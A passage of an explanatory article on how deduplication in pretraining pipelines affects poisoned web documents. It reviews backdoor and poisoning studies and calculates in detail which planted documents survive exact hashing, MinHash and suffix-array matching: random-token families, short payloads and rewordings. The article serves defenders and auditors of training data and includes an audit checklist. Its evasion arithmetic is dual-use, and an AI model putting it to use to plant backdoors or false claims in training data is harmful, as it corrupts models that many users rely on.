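# How deduplicating a training corpus affects poisoned documents

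## Why corpora are deduplicated and what a poisoned document needs

A language model acquires its general abilities during pretraining, when it adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. Builders take most of the corpus from the public web and deduplicate it before training, which means removing repeated text. Because anyone can publish on the web, the corpus may also contain poisoned documents, which somebody planted in order to change the model. Deduplication sometimes reduces these documents to one, sometimes misses them, and in some pipelines gives them more weight. The outcome depends on choices that builders mostly made for other reasons.

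### From web page to training text

Most builders of open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that visits billions of web pages and publishes what it finds in dated releases, or snapshots. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives the size of a recent one: 2.14 billion pages, fetched between August 7 and August 20. A corpus usually combines many snapshots. The Allen Institute for AI, whose report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the making of an open language model in unusual detail, used 104 of them, running to the end of 2024. Its web pipeline had these steps:

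1. Text extraction. Software strips the HTML from each page and keeps the readable text. One page yields one document.
2. Filtering. Rules discard pages from blocked addresses, documents that are too short or too long, and documents full of symbols, spam phrases or internal repetition. A classifier then keeps only English. This took the pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.
3. Deduplication. The builders removed exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages, which took the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.
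4. Classification. Two small models assigned each document a topic and a quality score.
5. Mixing and upsampling. The builders decided how much text to draw from each source and topic, and they repeated the best-scoring web documents, up to seven times.

Deduplication removed three of every four documents that passed the filters. Other pipelines order the steps differently. For example, *Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus behind the institute's earlier models, puts deduplication in the mixing step, and the software upsamples a source by reading the same files several times. In any pipeline, deliberate repetition has to come after deduplication, which would otherwise remove the repeated copies.

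### Why the web repeats itself

One cause of duplication is that the crawler revisits addresses. Only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 snapshot came from new addresses, so about two thirds were return visits. In the June snapshot, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 479 million of 2.10 billion pages were at new addresses, so over three quarters were return visits.

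A page may have changed by the time a crawler returns to it. Common Crawl also publishes statistics, running to late 2024, on how far its monthly crawls overlap. Measured by content digest (a fingerprint that changes if the content changes at all), the overlap is very small, about the size of the measurement error. Yet 67% of documents in the *Olmo 3* pool were exact copies of another document. This is probably partly because extraction removes the markup, where much of the change between visits happens. A hundred snapshots also give a page many more chances to match than two do.

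Publishers also copy one another. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked for duplicates in four widely used datasets. They found the same news agency story on several sites, identical except that one version opened with the name of a town and the other with the agency's initials. Near-duplicates made up 13.6% of the training documents in RealNews, a collection of news articles, and 0.4% of those in English Wikipedia.

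Corpora also contain text that no one wrote for the page it appears on. Website software inserts the same menus and notices on many pages. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that a stock line from blog comment sections was among the most frequent ten-word sequences in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl. In the same dataset, Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage about wedding design that occurred 61,036 times, and travel advertisements that a program had filled in with different cities and dates. The largest group of near-identical pages contained 250,933 pages, even though C4's creators had already removed some repeated text.

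Some repetition is deliberate. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile, another well-known corpus, were duplicates, and attributed this to its makers oversampling certain sources. About half of RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama model, also consisted of duplicates.

### The original reasons for removing duplicates

Lee and colleagues argued for thorough deduplication in 2021 on grounds of model quality and cost. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. When the models generated text freely, 1.9% of the first model's tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Deduplication cut this verbatim memorization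 about tenfold.

Another reason to deduplicate was to keep test text out of the training data. Builders hold back some documents to measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but 4.6% of the held-back documents in C4, and 14.4% in RealNews, had a near-copy in the training portion. A model that has memorized its training text scores too well on such documents. The deduplicated datasets were also up to 19% smaller, so they took less compute to train on, and the resulting models predicted new text as well or better.

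This 2021 paper comes closest to a security concern when it discusses privacy, since a model that repeats its training text may repeat somebody's personal details. Lee and colleagues did not study the downsides of deduplication, though they pointed out that it can remove the attribution from a text and leave the rest.

Four years later, *Olmo 3* gives much the same reasons for deduplicating. Training on deduplicated text is more efficient, and repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. It adds that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, and that the model's builders knowingly gave up this signal so that they could start from a clean base and choose which documents to repeat.

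*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, treats duplicate data as a separate risk from poisoning. It recommends deduplication because duplicates can skew a model and cause overfitting (too close a fit to the training examples). For poisoning, it recommends other measures, including anomaly detection, checks on where data came from, and adding more clean data. That division seems fair given the evidence from 2021, which concerned accidental repetition, but deduplication also processes an attacker's documents.

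### What a poisoned document is for

Poisoning means placing documents where they may enter a training corpus, in order to change how the trained model behaves. The payload is the part of the document meant to cause that change. Any ordinary text around it may be someone else's, as when the payload is a comment beneath a stranger's article.

The first is a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines this as malicious behaviour that a model exhibits only under very specific conditions, such as when the input contains a trigger phrase. The model might comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, or repeat a confidential prompt, as in an attack tested in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers do not know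 the trigger.

An attacker may instead want the model to make a false claim or express a preference. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favour one printer brand over another, or falsely state that one river is longer than another. Such an attack needs no trigger, and it affects every user who asks about the subject.

The remaining aim, degraded output, overlaps with the backdoor, because the usual experiment trains a model to write gibberish after a trigger and normally otherwise. An attacker could use such a trigger to stop people getting useful answers on a particular topic, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists as one goal.

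A trigger has to reach the model letter for letter, whereas a claim can be reworded without changing its meaning. Graf and colleagues measured this difference by having a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, as some corpus builders now do to improve the prose of their corpora. The claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages, a trigger phrase in 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. Paraphrasing is a separate step from deduplication, but the result is relevant to both because a message that survives rewording can also exist in many versions that do not match one another.

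### Four counts

Between the attacker's keyboard and the model, the number of poisoned documents changes several times. It helps to keep four counts apart:

- Documents posted: how many the attacker managed to place on the web.
- Documents captured: how many of those the crawler fetched with the payload still in the extracted text.
- Surviving count: how many are left after filtering and deduplication.
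- Exposure count: how many times the model sees those documents during training, after any upsampling.

Studies of poisoning tend to insert the poisoned documents directly into the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this and stated the attacker's budget as a share of the data, usually 0.1% of all tokens. Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 documents can suffice, used direct insertion too. Graf and colleagues instead estimated how often a payload posted as a comment on someone else's page would reach the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from one Common Crawl snapshot, then replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poisoned ones, without touching any live site. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters of the Olmo 3 pipeline. Multiplied together, these rates give about 0.13%.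 Out of 1,000 pages that an attacker tries, about 34 would have a comment section, 24 would still contain the payload after extraction, and one or two would pass the filters.

The estimate is rough, and the first factor is probably too high because it counts all pages that show comments. Graf and colleagues also break these pages down by platform, and fewer than a quarter accepted comments from someone without an account. For an attacker who doesn't register anywhere, 0.13% would shrink to about 0.03%. The estimate is also based on a single pipeline.

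Adding a filter for duplicate documents did not change survival in this experiment. The payloads averaged 37.5 words, and each sat on a page whose other text was different, so the pages were unlikely to match. A sample from one snapshot also contains few repeat visits to the same page, so the result is weak evidence about a corpus that combines a hundred snapshots.

A crawl can completely miss text that appears on a page. Graf and colleagues found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. Timing also affects whether text is captured. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself twice a month on a known schedule, and *AI Data Security* warns that an edit made just before a copy can enter it before anyone corrects the page.

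A poisoned document that survives deduplication may be used in training several times or not at all, depending partly on its source. *Olmo 3* reports a pool of 34.1 billion tokens from FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, and 152 billion tokens drawn from it, so the average page was used about four and a half times. For general web pages, the pool held 8.14 trillion tokens and 4.51 trillion were drawn, an average of 0.55 uses per page. About two thirds of the general web documents were not used at all. A page planted in the mathematical set would have had, on average, eight times the exposure of one in the general pool. Training on the whole corpus more than once multiplies every exposure count again.

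### A thousand copies and a thousand rewordings

Suppose someone writes a false article about a company and places it on 1,000 web pages, either with the same text on every page or with a different wording on each. The figures below are invented, but the steps are those of an ordinary pipeline.

| | 1,000 identical copies | 1,000 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Documents posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Documents captured | 800 | 800 |
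| Passed by the filters | 800 | 600 |
| Surviving count | 1 | 600 |
| Exposure count, if the model sees each kept document twice | 2 | 1,200 |

The crawler treats the identical copies and the rewordings alike. A filter that looks only at the text either keeps or removes all 800 identical copies, but it evaluates each of the 800 rewordings separately. Deduplication then reduces the identical copies to one document. Without this step, the model would have seen the article 1,600 times. The remaining copy is still false, because deduplication doesn't check whether the text is true.

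The 600 in the right-hand column is the attacker's best case, in which no two rewordings are similar enough to match. With lighter edits, some would still match, and between 1 and 600 would survive. The left-hand column can change too. If the builder searches for duplicates in separate parts of the corpus, each part may keep its own copy. If the builder repeats a kept document according to how many copies it once had, the lone article regains some of the weight it lost. There is a reasonable argument for treating repetition as evidence. *AI Data Security* suggests that developers might trust an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites, which an attacker with 1,000 pages is already trying to do.

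Someone who builds or audits a corpus therefore needs to know how many planted documents remain and how heavily each one counts. Neither can be determined from the share of documents that deduplication removed, which is the figure builders usually publish. A pipeline that discards 75% of its documents could leave one of the attacker's 800 captured pages or most of them.

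## Matching whole documents: hashes and MinHash

Many families of planted documents would share much of their text without being identical. Whether deduplication removes them depends on how the software decides that two documents are the same. Large pipelines often remove identical copies with a fast exact comparison, then look for nearly identical documents with an approximate one, usually MinHash.

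### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number. The same text always produces the same number, while a text that differs by one character produces an unrelated one. To find exact duplicates, the software computes this number for every document, sorts the results, and keeps one document for each number. This avoids comparing texts directly, which matters in a corpus of billions of documents.

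Two different texts could produce the same hash, but long hashes make the chance negligible. *Olmo 3* used 128-bit hashes, which can take about 3.4 × 10^38 values. Its pool of 38.7 billion documents contained about 7.5 × 10^20 pairs, so the chance that any two different documents shared a hash was about 2 in 10^18.

The builders first removed identical copies within each Common Crawl snapshot, which took out 24% of the original pool, and then across all the snapshots, which took out another 43%. These steps cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

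An attacker's word-for-word copies disappear in the same way, provided that the software compares all of them with one another.

However, changing a single character changes the hash, so the method no longer finds the match. Ordinary pages often change this much because they print the date or a visitor count. Lee and colleagues show two copies of a sentence from a news dataset that differ only in a comma and in a space before the full stop, and an exact hash gives them unrelated numbers.

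RealNews, the news collection in which Lee and colleagues found so many near-duplicates, had been deduplicated with a looser rule. It hashed only the first 100 characters of each article and discarded any article whose opening had already appeared. This rule discards a new article that happens to open like an old one, and it keeps a copied article if someone has changed the opening. Lee and colleagues counted the near-duplicates that remained after this step.

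### What normalisation changes

Normalisation means editing the text before hashing it so that trivial differences disappear. The software might convert everything to lower case, delete punctuation, collapse repeated spaces, and replace curly quotation marks with straight ones. The builder can use the normalised version only for the comparison and keep the original text for training. Once punctuation and extra spaces are removed, the two copies of the news sentence are identical, so their hashes match.

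Text extraction has a similar effect. Two pages may carry the same article under different menus, and they match only if the extraction software strips out every menu item.

A rule that ignores more differences between pages catches more copies but also makes more mistakes. Replacing every digit with a placeholder, for example, would match pages that differ only in a date or a visitor count. It would also match two weather reports that differ only in their temperatures, and the builder would lose one of them.

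Normalisation does not make two documents match if even one word differs. Lee and colleagues found travel advertisements in C4 that use nearly the same words to offer different flights, such as one from Canada to Switzerland and another from the USA to Croatia. Normalisation therefore protects a corpus against accidental variation and against an attacker who varies only capitals and punctuation, but not against one who substitutes a single word.

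### Measuring how much two documents share

Approximate matching needs a measure of similarity, and the usual one starts by listing each document's word 5-grams, which are its runs of five consecutive words. The phrase "the old bridge closed in March" contains two, "the old bridge closed in" and "old bridge closed in March". A document of 200 words contains 196, because the last four words cannot start a run of five.

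The Jaccard similarity of two documents A and B is the number of 5-grams that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 when the documents have exactly the same 5-grams and 0 when they have none in common.

Suppose two copies of a 200-word document differ in one word in the middle. Each copy has 196 5-grams, and five of them contain that word. The copies share the other 191, and each has five that the other lacks, so their similarity is 191/201, or 0.95. Ten such changes spread through the text, as in a form letter with ten one-word blanks, alter 50 of the 196 5-grams and lower the similarity to 146/246, or 0.59. Replacing the last 50 words with new text also alters 50 and gives the same similarity.

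What counts as a word depends on the language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, some of them written without visible marks between words. Each language's text was split into words with software made for that language, or for a related language where none existed. *Olmo 3* and Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by counting runs of five tokens instead of five words, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

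### Signatures and bands

After exact deduplication, the *Olmo 3* pool still contained about 8 × 10^19 pairs of documents, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers, called a signature, and uses the signatures to pick out the pairs that deserve attention. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues published, it works as follows:

1. Cut the document into word 5-grams.
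2. Apply a hash function to every 5-gram and keep only the smallest resulting number.
3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions. The 112 smallest numbers are the signature.
4. Divide the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers. (The paper calls the bands buckets.)
5. For each band, put documents into the same bucket if all 8 of their numbers agree. Documents that share a bucket in any band are a possible match.

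Step 2 works because every 5-gram that occurs in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents keep the same number if both contain the 5-gram with the smallest hash, and different numbers if only one does. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared 5-grams divided by the total, which is the Jaccard similarity.

Now call the similarity s, the number of bands b and the numbers in each band r. The chance that two documents agree on all r numbers in a band is s^r. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a band is 1 − s^r, and the chance that this happens in every band is (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of at least one full agreement, which makes the two documents a possible match, is therefore

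1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table shows this probability for the 14 bands of 8 used by Penedo and colleagues, the 26 bands of 11 that *Olmo 3* used for web pages, and the 450 bands of 20 used by Lee and colleagues. The paper by Lee and colleagues swaps the letters b and r.

| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
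| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 |

None of these settings has a sharp threshold. *Olmo 3* describes the 14 bands of 8 as targeting pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75, but they miss 23% of pairs at exactly 0.75 and catch one in five at 0.6. The 450 bands of 20 have a sharper threshold, but they need 9,000 numbers for every document instead of 112, which takes much more computation across billions of documents.

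### 250 documents from one template

The table gives the chance of a match for a single pair of documents. An attacker plants many documents, and that chance is different for a group.

An attacker might plant 250 documents of 200 words each that share a 150-word template and differ only in the last 50 words. Each document then has 196 5-grams, of which 146 come from the template and 50 are unique to it. Any two documents share 146 of the 246 distinct 5-grams they contain between them (146 + 50 + 50), which gives a similarity of 0.59. With 14 bands of 8 hashes each, the software has about a 20% chance of matching any given pair.

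Each document has 249 possible partners, but it is not certain to match any of them, because the matches all arise from the same 146 5-grams and so are not independent. If they were independent, the chance of finding no match would be about 0.8^249, which is practically zero.

Consider one document and one hash function. The smallest number comes from the template with probability 146/196, or about 0.745, and otherwise from the document's own ending. When it comes from the template, it is the same number that the template alone would have produced. If this happens for all 8 numbers in a band, the document falls into a bucket that the template creates, and so does every other document for which the same thing happens. The chance for one band is 0.745^8, or about 9.5%. Over 14 bands, the chance that a document falls into at least one of these template buckets is

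1 − (1 − (146/196)^8)^14 ≈ 0.75

So about 188 of the 250 documents land in a template bucket. The other 62 or so land in none and match nothing, although their text resembles the template just as closely.

Each of the 14 template buckets holds about 24 documents on average. Some documents fall into two or more buckets, which connects the buckets. If the software merges all connected documents into one cluster and keeps one, about 63 documents remain, including the 62 that were unmatched. This is an average over many possible sets of hash functions, and a different set could easily move the result by 20 documents either way.

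The outcome is very different if the software then checks each pair. It calculates the similarity of every two documents that share a bucket and drops the match if their similarity is below a threshold, say 0.8. Every pair in the family has a similarity of 0.59, so the software drops every match and all 250 documents remain.

When the software merges without checking, the number of documents that remain depends heavily on the length of the template. One document would normally remain with a 180-word template, compared with about 240 with a 100-word template. The size of the family hardly affects the share that remains. A thousand documents with the 150-word template would leave about 249, because each has a one-in-four chance of matching nothing.

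### Merging linked documents or checking pairs

Lee and colleagues linked any two documents that counted as a match and treated all documents connected by a chain of links as one cluster. Two documents could therefore end up in the same cluster without resembling each other much.

Their two flight advertisements seem to be a case of this. The pair shares only 19 of 66 word 5-grams, a similarity of 0.29, and the settings they used would almost never match such a pair directly. But C4 contains many advertisements from the same program, and one that shared more fields with each of the two probably connected them.

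Lee and colleagues did check each pair before linking it, but with a different measure, edit similarity. To calculate it, one counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other, divides by the length of the longer document, and subtracts the result from 1. They linked only pairs that scored above 0.8. The flight advertisements score 0.81 when counted in words.

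In the template example, turning one document into another takes up to 50 replacements in 200 words, so the edit similarity is about 0.75, or slightly higher where common words match. The check would not treat any pair as duplicates, and all 250 documents would remain. If the template had 161 fixed words and 39 that vary, the similarity would be just above the 0.8 threshold, and deduplication would leave only about three documents.

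*Olmo 3* used a different check in its web pipeline. The builders linked all documents that shared a bucket and grouped each chain of linked documents into a cluster. Within each cluster of fewer than 500 documents, they calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair, using runs of three tokens, and formed new clusters from the results.

For clusters of 500 or more, they ran MinHash again with much stricter settings, 200 bands of 31. At a similarity of 0.8, these settings match only 18% of pairs. In a family built on the 150-word template, only about 2% of the documents would fall into a template bucket. If the software compared a family of 1,000 all at once, it would therefore remove almost none of it.

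MinHash reduced the *Olmo 3* web pool from 12.8 billion documents to 9.8 billion, after exact hashing had removed nearly 26 billion. *Olmo 3* notes that MinHash would also have caught the identical copies, but exact hashing took so much less compute that running both saved a lot of time.

They deduplicated their collection of scientific PDFs differently, using 14 bands of 8 and leaving out the exhaustive check of pairs. This removed 2.3% of 160 million documents. If they merged linked documents as they did for web pages, a family of documents with a 150-word template would shrink to about a quarter of its size in the PDF collection but lose nothing in the web collection, though both collections went into the same training corpus.

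The company Reflection describes another arrangement in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers its first open-weight model. Its software matches documents in three stages:

1. Exact hashing removes identical documents.
2. MinHash produces candidate clusters and pairs.
3. A token-level edit distance, similar to the measure used by Lee and colleagues, narrows the candidates down. When a pair reaches the threshold, the software removes the document with the lower rank, which depends on its source and quality.

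The company wanted to find as many duplicates as possible and to do it quickly, and accepted that it would remove some documents that were not real duplicates. To limit computation on highly repetitive clusters and very long documents, it sometimes skipped the full edit-distance comparison and removed documents by rank alone. A large family of documents built from one template might well count as a highly repetitive cluster. If so, this pipeline would remove most of the family, whereas the one in *Olmo 3* would apply a stricter test for duplicates and keep most of it.

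Checking pairs before merging protects honest documents that share a template. Two property listings may carry the same 150 words of legal text but describe different houses, and merging without a check would discard three quarters of such documents. A builder who skips the check loses some genuine text and gains some protection against templated poisons, though that protection is uneven. Whether 63 documents are still enough to influence a model depends on how many the attack needs.

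### Documents that share almost no text

Templates at least give MinHash something to find. The poisoned documents in the best-known pretraining experiments contain almost nothing that it could match. Souly and colleagues built each one from three parts:

- the opening of a randomly chosen document from The Pile, between 0 and 1,000 characters long;
- the trigger phrase;
- between 400 and 900 tokens of gibberish, each drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary.

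The o200k_base vocabulary has roughly 200,000 entries, so the chance that two random runs of five tokens (5-grams) match is about 1 in 3 × 10^26. Even with hundreds of 5-grams in each document, two poisoned documents will almost never share one in their gibberish. The openings come from different sources, and the trigger phrase is too short to add more than a few shared 5-grams. The similarity of any two poisoned documents is therefore close to 0, and all 250 would pass through MinHash with any of the settings above.

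A poisoned document is also unlikely to match the genuine document whose opening it borrowed. A thousand characters of English make roughly 250 tokens, and the shortest gibberish is 400 tokens. Even if the genuine document contained only the borrowed opening, the similarity would be at most about 0.38, and MinHash with 14 bands of 8 would match the pair less than 1% of the time.

The researchers chose random text because they needed a backdoor whose effect they could measure during pretraining, and it is easy to measure whether a model produces gibberish after a trigger. The variety that helps these documents escape deduplication is a side effect. Other filters might still remove them, since random tokens do not look like English.

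The table compares this family with identical copies and with the template example, all starting from 250 documents. The calculations use 14 bands of 8, and the last column also applies a threshold of 0.8.

| Planted documents | Left after exact hashing | Left after MinHash, linked documents merged | Left after MinHash with a check of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 150-word template, 50 words different | 250 | about 63 | 250 |
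| Random openings and random tokens | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Whole-document matching also misses a payload inserted into other people's pages, even if the payload is identical every time. Suppose an attacker posts the same 38-word comment on many 500-word pages. The comment contains 34 5-grams, and each page has about 496 in total. Two such pages share 34 of about 958 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.04. MinHash compares whole documents, so a payload adds less to the similarity when more ordinary text surrounds it.

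The surrounding text can also cause a match. If the crawler fetched one of these pages before and after the comment appeared, the two versions would have a similarity of about 0.93, and MinHash would almost certainly match them. Whether the payload survives then depends on which version the builder keeps.

### What experiments have measured

Most of these outcomes follow from arithmetic. Souly and colleagues inserted their poisoned documents directly, so their main experiments do not show how many would have survived deduplication. They name filtering the data before training as one direction for future work on defences. Graf and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their duplicate filter had no effect, as the calculation for payloads on different pages predicts, but their experiment did not include families of documents built from one template.

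The clearest measured comparison between identical and varied poisons comes from a study of systems that search a database while answering a question and give the results to the model. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) planted entries in databases where each entry consisted of an image and a text. The model reads the planted entries when it answers, and its parameters don't change. For each targeted question, *Poisoned-MRAG* planted five entries meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, such as naming Buckingham Palace when the picture shows the White House.

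The experiments tested two versions of the attack. In one, all five entries for a question contained a copy of the image in the question. In the other, the entries contained generated images, each altered slightly. Deduplication computed a SHA-256 hash (a standard hash function) of every image in the database and deleted entries whose image was a repeat.

With identical images, this left one planted entry out of five. The retrieval success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.33, the rate expected when one of three retrieved entries is planted. On InfoSeek, a database of 481,782 entries, the model gave the attacker's answer to 54% of the targeted questions, down from 98%. On OVEN, the other database, the figure fell from 96% to 78%. With varied images, the results did not change, and the attack still succeeded for 94% of the questions on InfoSeek and 88% on OVEN.

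The finding about matching probably applies to a training corpus too, because a hash works the same way on any data. The success of the single remaining entry doesn't carry over, because a search brings that entry straight to the model when someone asks the question, whereas a single document in a training corpus is one among billions.

The choice of what to hash matters as much as the hash function. Liu and colleagues hashed only the images. The planted texts seem to have differed from one entry to the next, so hashing image and text together would probably have found no duplicates.

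MinHash can perform worse than its formula suggests. *Improve MinhashLSH for Deduplication on Large Scale Dataset* (Huang, 2025) describes a small test from an internship at Preferred Networks. A language model wrote some of the 1,500 test documents to be completely distinct, and the rest were copies of these, some with parts deleted or words changed. Almost every document that MinHash flagged was a real duplicate (a precision of 0.997), but it found only 54% of the real duplicates, even though most of the test documents had a similarity close to 1, where the formula predicts a nearly certain match.

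Huang does not explain the gap. Perhaps some of the edited documents had changed enough to fall below the test's similarity threshold of 0.8 but were still labeled duplicates. In a further test with similarities between 0.3 and 0.9, MinHash matched no pairs. Huang takes this as a sign that it makes no false matches, but some pairs above 0.8 should have matched, so the settings may have been too strict. The test is too small to show what a large pipeline would miss.

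## Matching repeated passages and similar meanings

Whole-document matching misses a payload that an attacker repeats on many otherwise different pages. Substring deduplication looks for the repeated passage and cuts it out of the surrounding documents. Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning, so it can match paraphrases that share no long run of words. Builders who use either method usually run it after the document-level steps.

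### How a suffix array finds a repeat

A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in the alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana", which has six:

| Starts at letter | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
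| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
| 3 | nana | 2 |

Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, so the software only has to compare each row with the one above it. If the minimum length is three letters, only the third row qualifies. It shares "ana" with the row above, and that string starts at letters 2 and 4. A minimum of two would add "na", which starts at letters 3 and 5.

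For a corpus, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and did the same thing. Building the array for C4, which is 350 GB of text, took almost 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory. Removing the repeats took less than an hour more. The text has to fit in memory, so the builders of *Olmo 3* split their web pool, which held about 42 trillion bytes at this step, into 57 shards and searched each one separately.

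### Minimum lengths and what the software removes

The software needs a minimum match length because short repeats are common in ordinary language; Lee and colleagues found that runs of fewer than 10 tokens recur constantly. They checked 25-token repeats by hand, found no false matches, and doubled the length to be safe. The resulting minimum of 50 tokens is roughly 38 English words. *Olmo 3* used a minimum of 500 bytes, or about 85 words.

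With the 50-token minimum, the software removed 7.18% of the tokens in C4. It also found a repeated 50-token passage in 77% of the documents that near-duplicate matching removed from C4, so the two methods mostly found the same material.

Descriptions of the method disagree about whether a copy of a repeated passage remains. Lee and colleagues write that when two documents share a long enough passage, the software removes it from one of them. *Olmo 3* reports keeping at least one occurrence of each passage, unlike earlier suffix-array methods, which implies that the earlier software could delete every copy. Deleting every copy removes a repeated poison more thoroughly, but it also erases a genuine passage that two websites happen to quote.

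In *Olmo 3*, substring deduplication removed 14% of the text, or about 6 trillion bytes, but reduced the number of documents only from 9.8 billion to 9.7 billion. The change in document count is therefore a very poor measure of how much substring deduplication altered a corpus.

### Planted passages, templates and comments

Suppose an attacker inserts the same 150-word payload, about 900 bytes long, into 250 different pages of 500 words each. Deduplication with a suffix array built over the whole corpus would remove the payload from 249 of them. All 250 pages would stay in the corpus, but only one would still be poisoned. If the software instead deduplicates each of 57 shards separately, and the pages are scattered among them at random, about 56 pages would still be poisoned.

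The repeated text has to be identical. If each copy of the payload named a different city halfway through, any two copies would share two runs of about 450 bytes, both below the 500-byte minimum. With the 50-token minimum, deduplication would remove both runs and leave only the name of the city.

In the family of 250 documents that share a 150-word template and differ in 50 words, the software cuts the template from nearly all of them and leaves the 50 words. If the payload is in those words, it survives in every document, and most of the documents now contain nothing else. *Olmo 3* filtered out short documents before it deduplicated, so that filter would not remove the shortened versions, although its quality classifier ran afterwards. If the payload is in the template, the cut removes it from nearly all of the documents. A backdoor with its trigger in the template and the unwanted behaviour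 in the varied text would probably stop working, because few documents would still contain both.

Substring matching would probably also trim the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, but with little effect. If the corpus also contains the genuine document from which one of them borrowed its opening, and the borrowed part is long enough, the software finds the match. It might cut the opening from the poisoned document, leaving the trigger and the gibberish intact, or from the genuine document, which would then start in the middle.

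A payload shorter than the minimum match length is never matched on its own. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 220 bytes. That is less than half the *Olmo 3* minimum, so the software would not match the same comment even if it appeared on a million different pages. The comments averaged about 50 tokens, so the minimum that Lee and colleagues chose would catch some and miss others. The documentation for text-dedup's *Suffix Array Substring*, an open-source tool, gives a default minimum of 100 bytes, which would catch nearly all of them.

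Lee and colleagues ran into the same limit with a benchmark of single news sentences. About 90% of the sentences were shorter than 50 tokens, so the software could not have matched them even if they were identical.

The minimum length applies to the whole repeated run, so a short comment can still be removed. If a 220-byte comment always follows the same 300 bytes of stock text, the run is 520 bytes long and the software cuts all of it. *Olmo 3* also removed short pieces of text between two longer repeated passages, so a comment between two long, repeated site notices would be removed even if it appeared nowhere else.

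Graf and colleagues did not test a filter for repeated passages, but their training experiments depended on heavy repetition. For each pair of companies, they drew the poison from 40 written examples. Their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.1% means roughly 26,000 copies of each example. If those copies were on different web pages, a filter that removes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes would leave all of them in place, while a 100-byte minimum applied to the whole corpus would leave about 40 comments in total.

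Lowering the minimum everywhere would start to remove short legal notices, proverbs and standard definitions from genuine pages. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from a page's main text so that builders can filter them differently. A builder who did this could also compare comments only with other comments, using a much lower minimum.

### Text that removal joins

Cutting a passage from the middle of a document joins the text before it to the text after it. For example, a news page might end its story with "The factory manager resigned in June." A long subscription notice that appears on every page of the site follows, and then a teaser for another story begins, "He was convicted of fraud in 2019." Once the software removes the notice, the two sentences are adjacent in the training text, and together they mean that the factory manager was convicted of fraud, which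 no one wrote.

Deduplication can also remove warnings. If a fact-checking site prints the same 100-word notice above every false story it reproduces, the software may keep the notice on a few pages and strip it from the rest, where the false stories would then look like ordinary text. Lee and colleagues raised a similar concern about attribution.

Someone auditing this step could check the following:

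- **The joins.** Take a sample of documents that lost text, compare them with the originals, and read both sides of each cut.
- **Filters that ran earlier.** A blocked phrase or a known trigger can form across a join, so any scan for such strings should run again on the output.
- **Short remainders.** Documents that lost most of their text may consist of little more than a payload.
- **The settings in the code.** These include the minimum length, its unit, and the number of copies kept. A limit of 500 bytes is about 500 letters of English but only about 170 Chinese characters.
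- **The edges of the cuts.** The documentation for text-dedup warns that its software records positions in bytes while the text consists of Unicode characters, so it may not remove the whole passage.

A builder can avoid false joins by starting a new document at every cut, though this leaves more short documents in the corpus.

### Counting copies across the whole corpus

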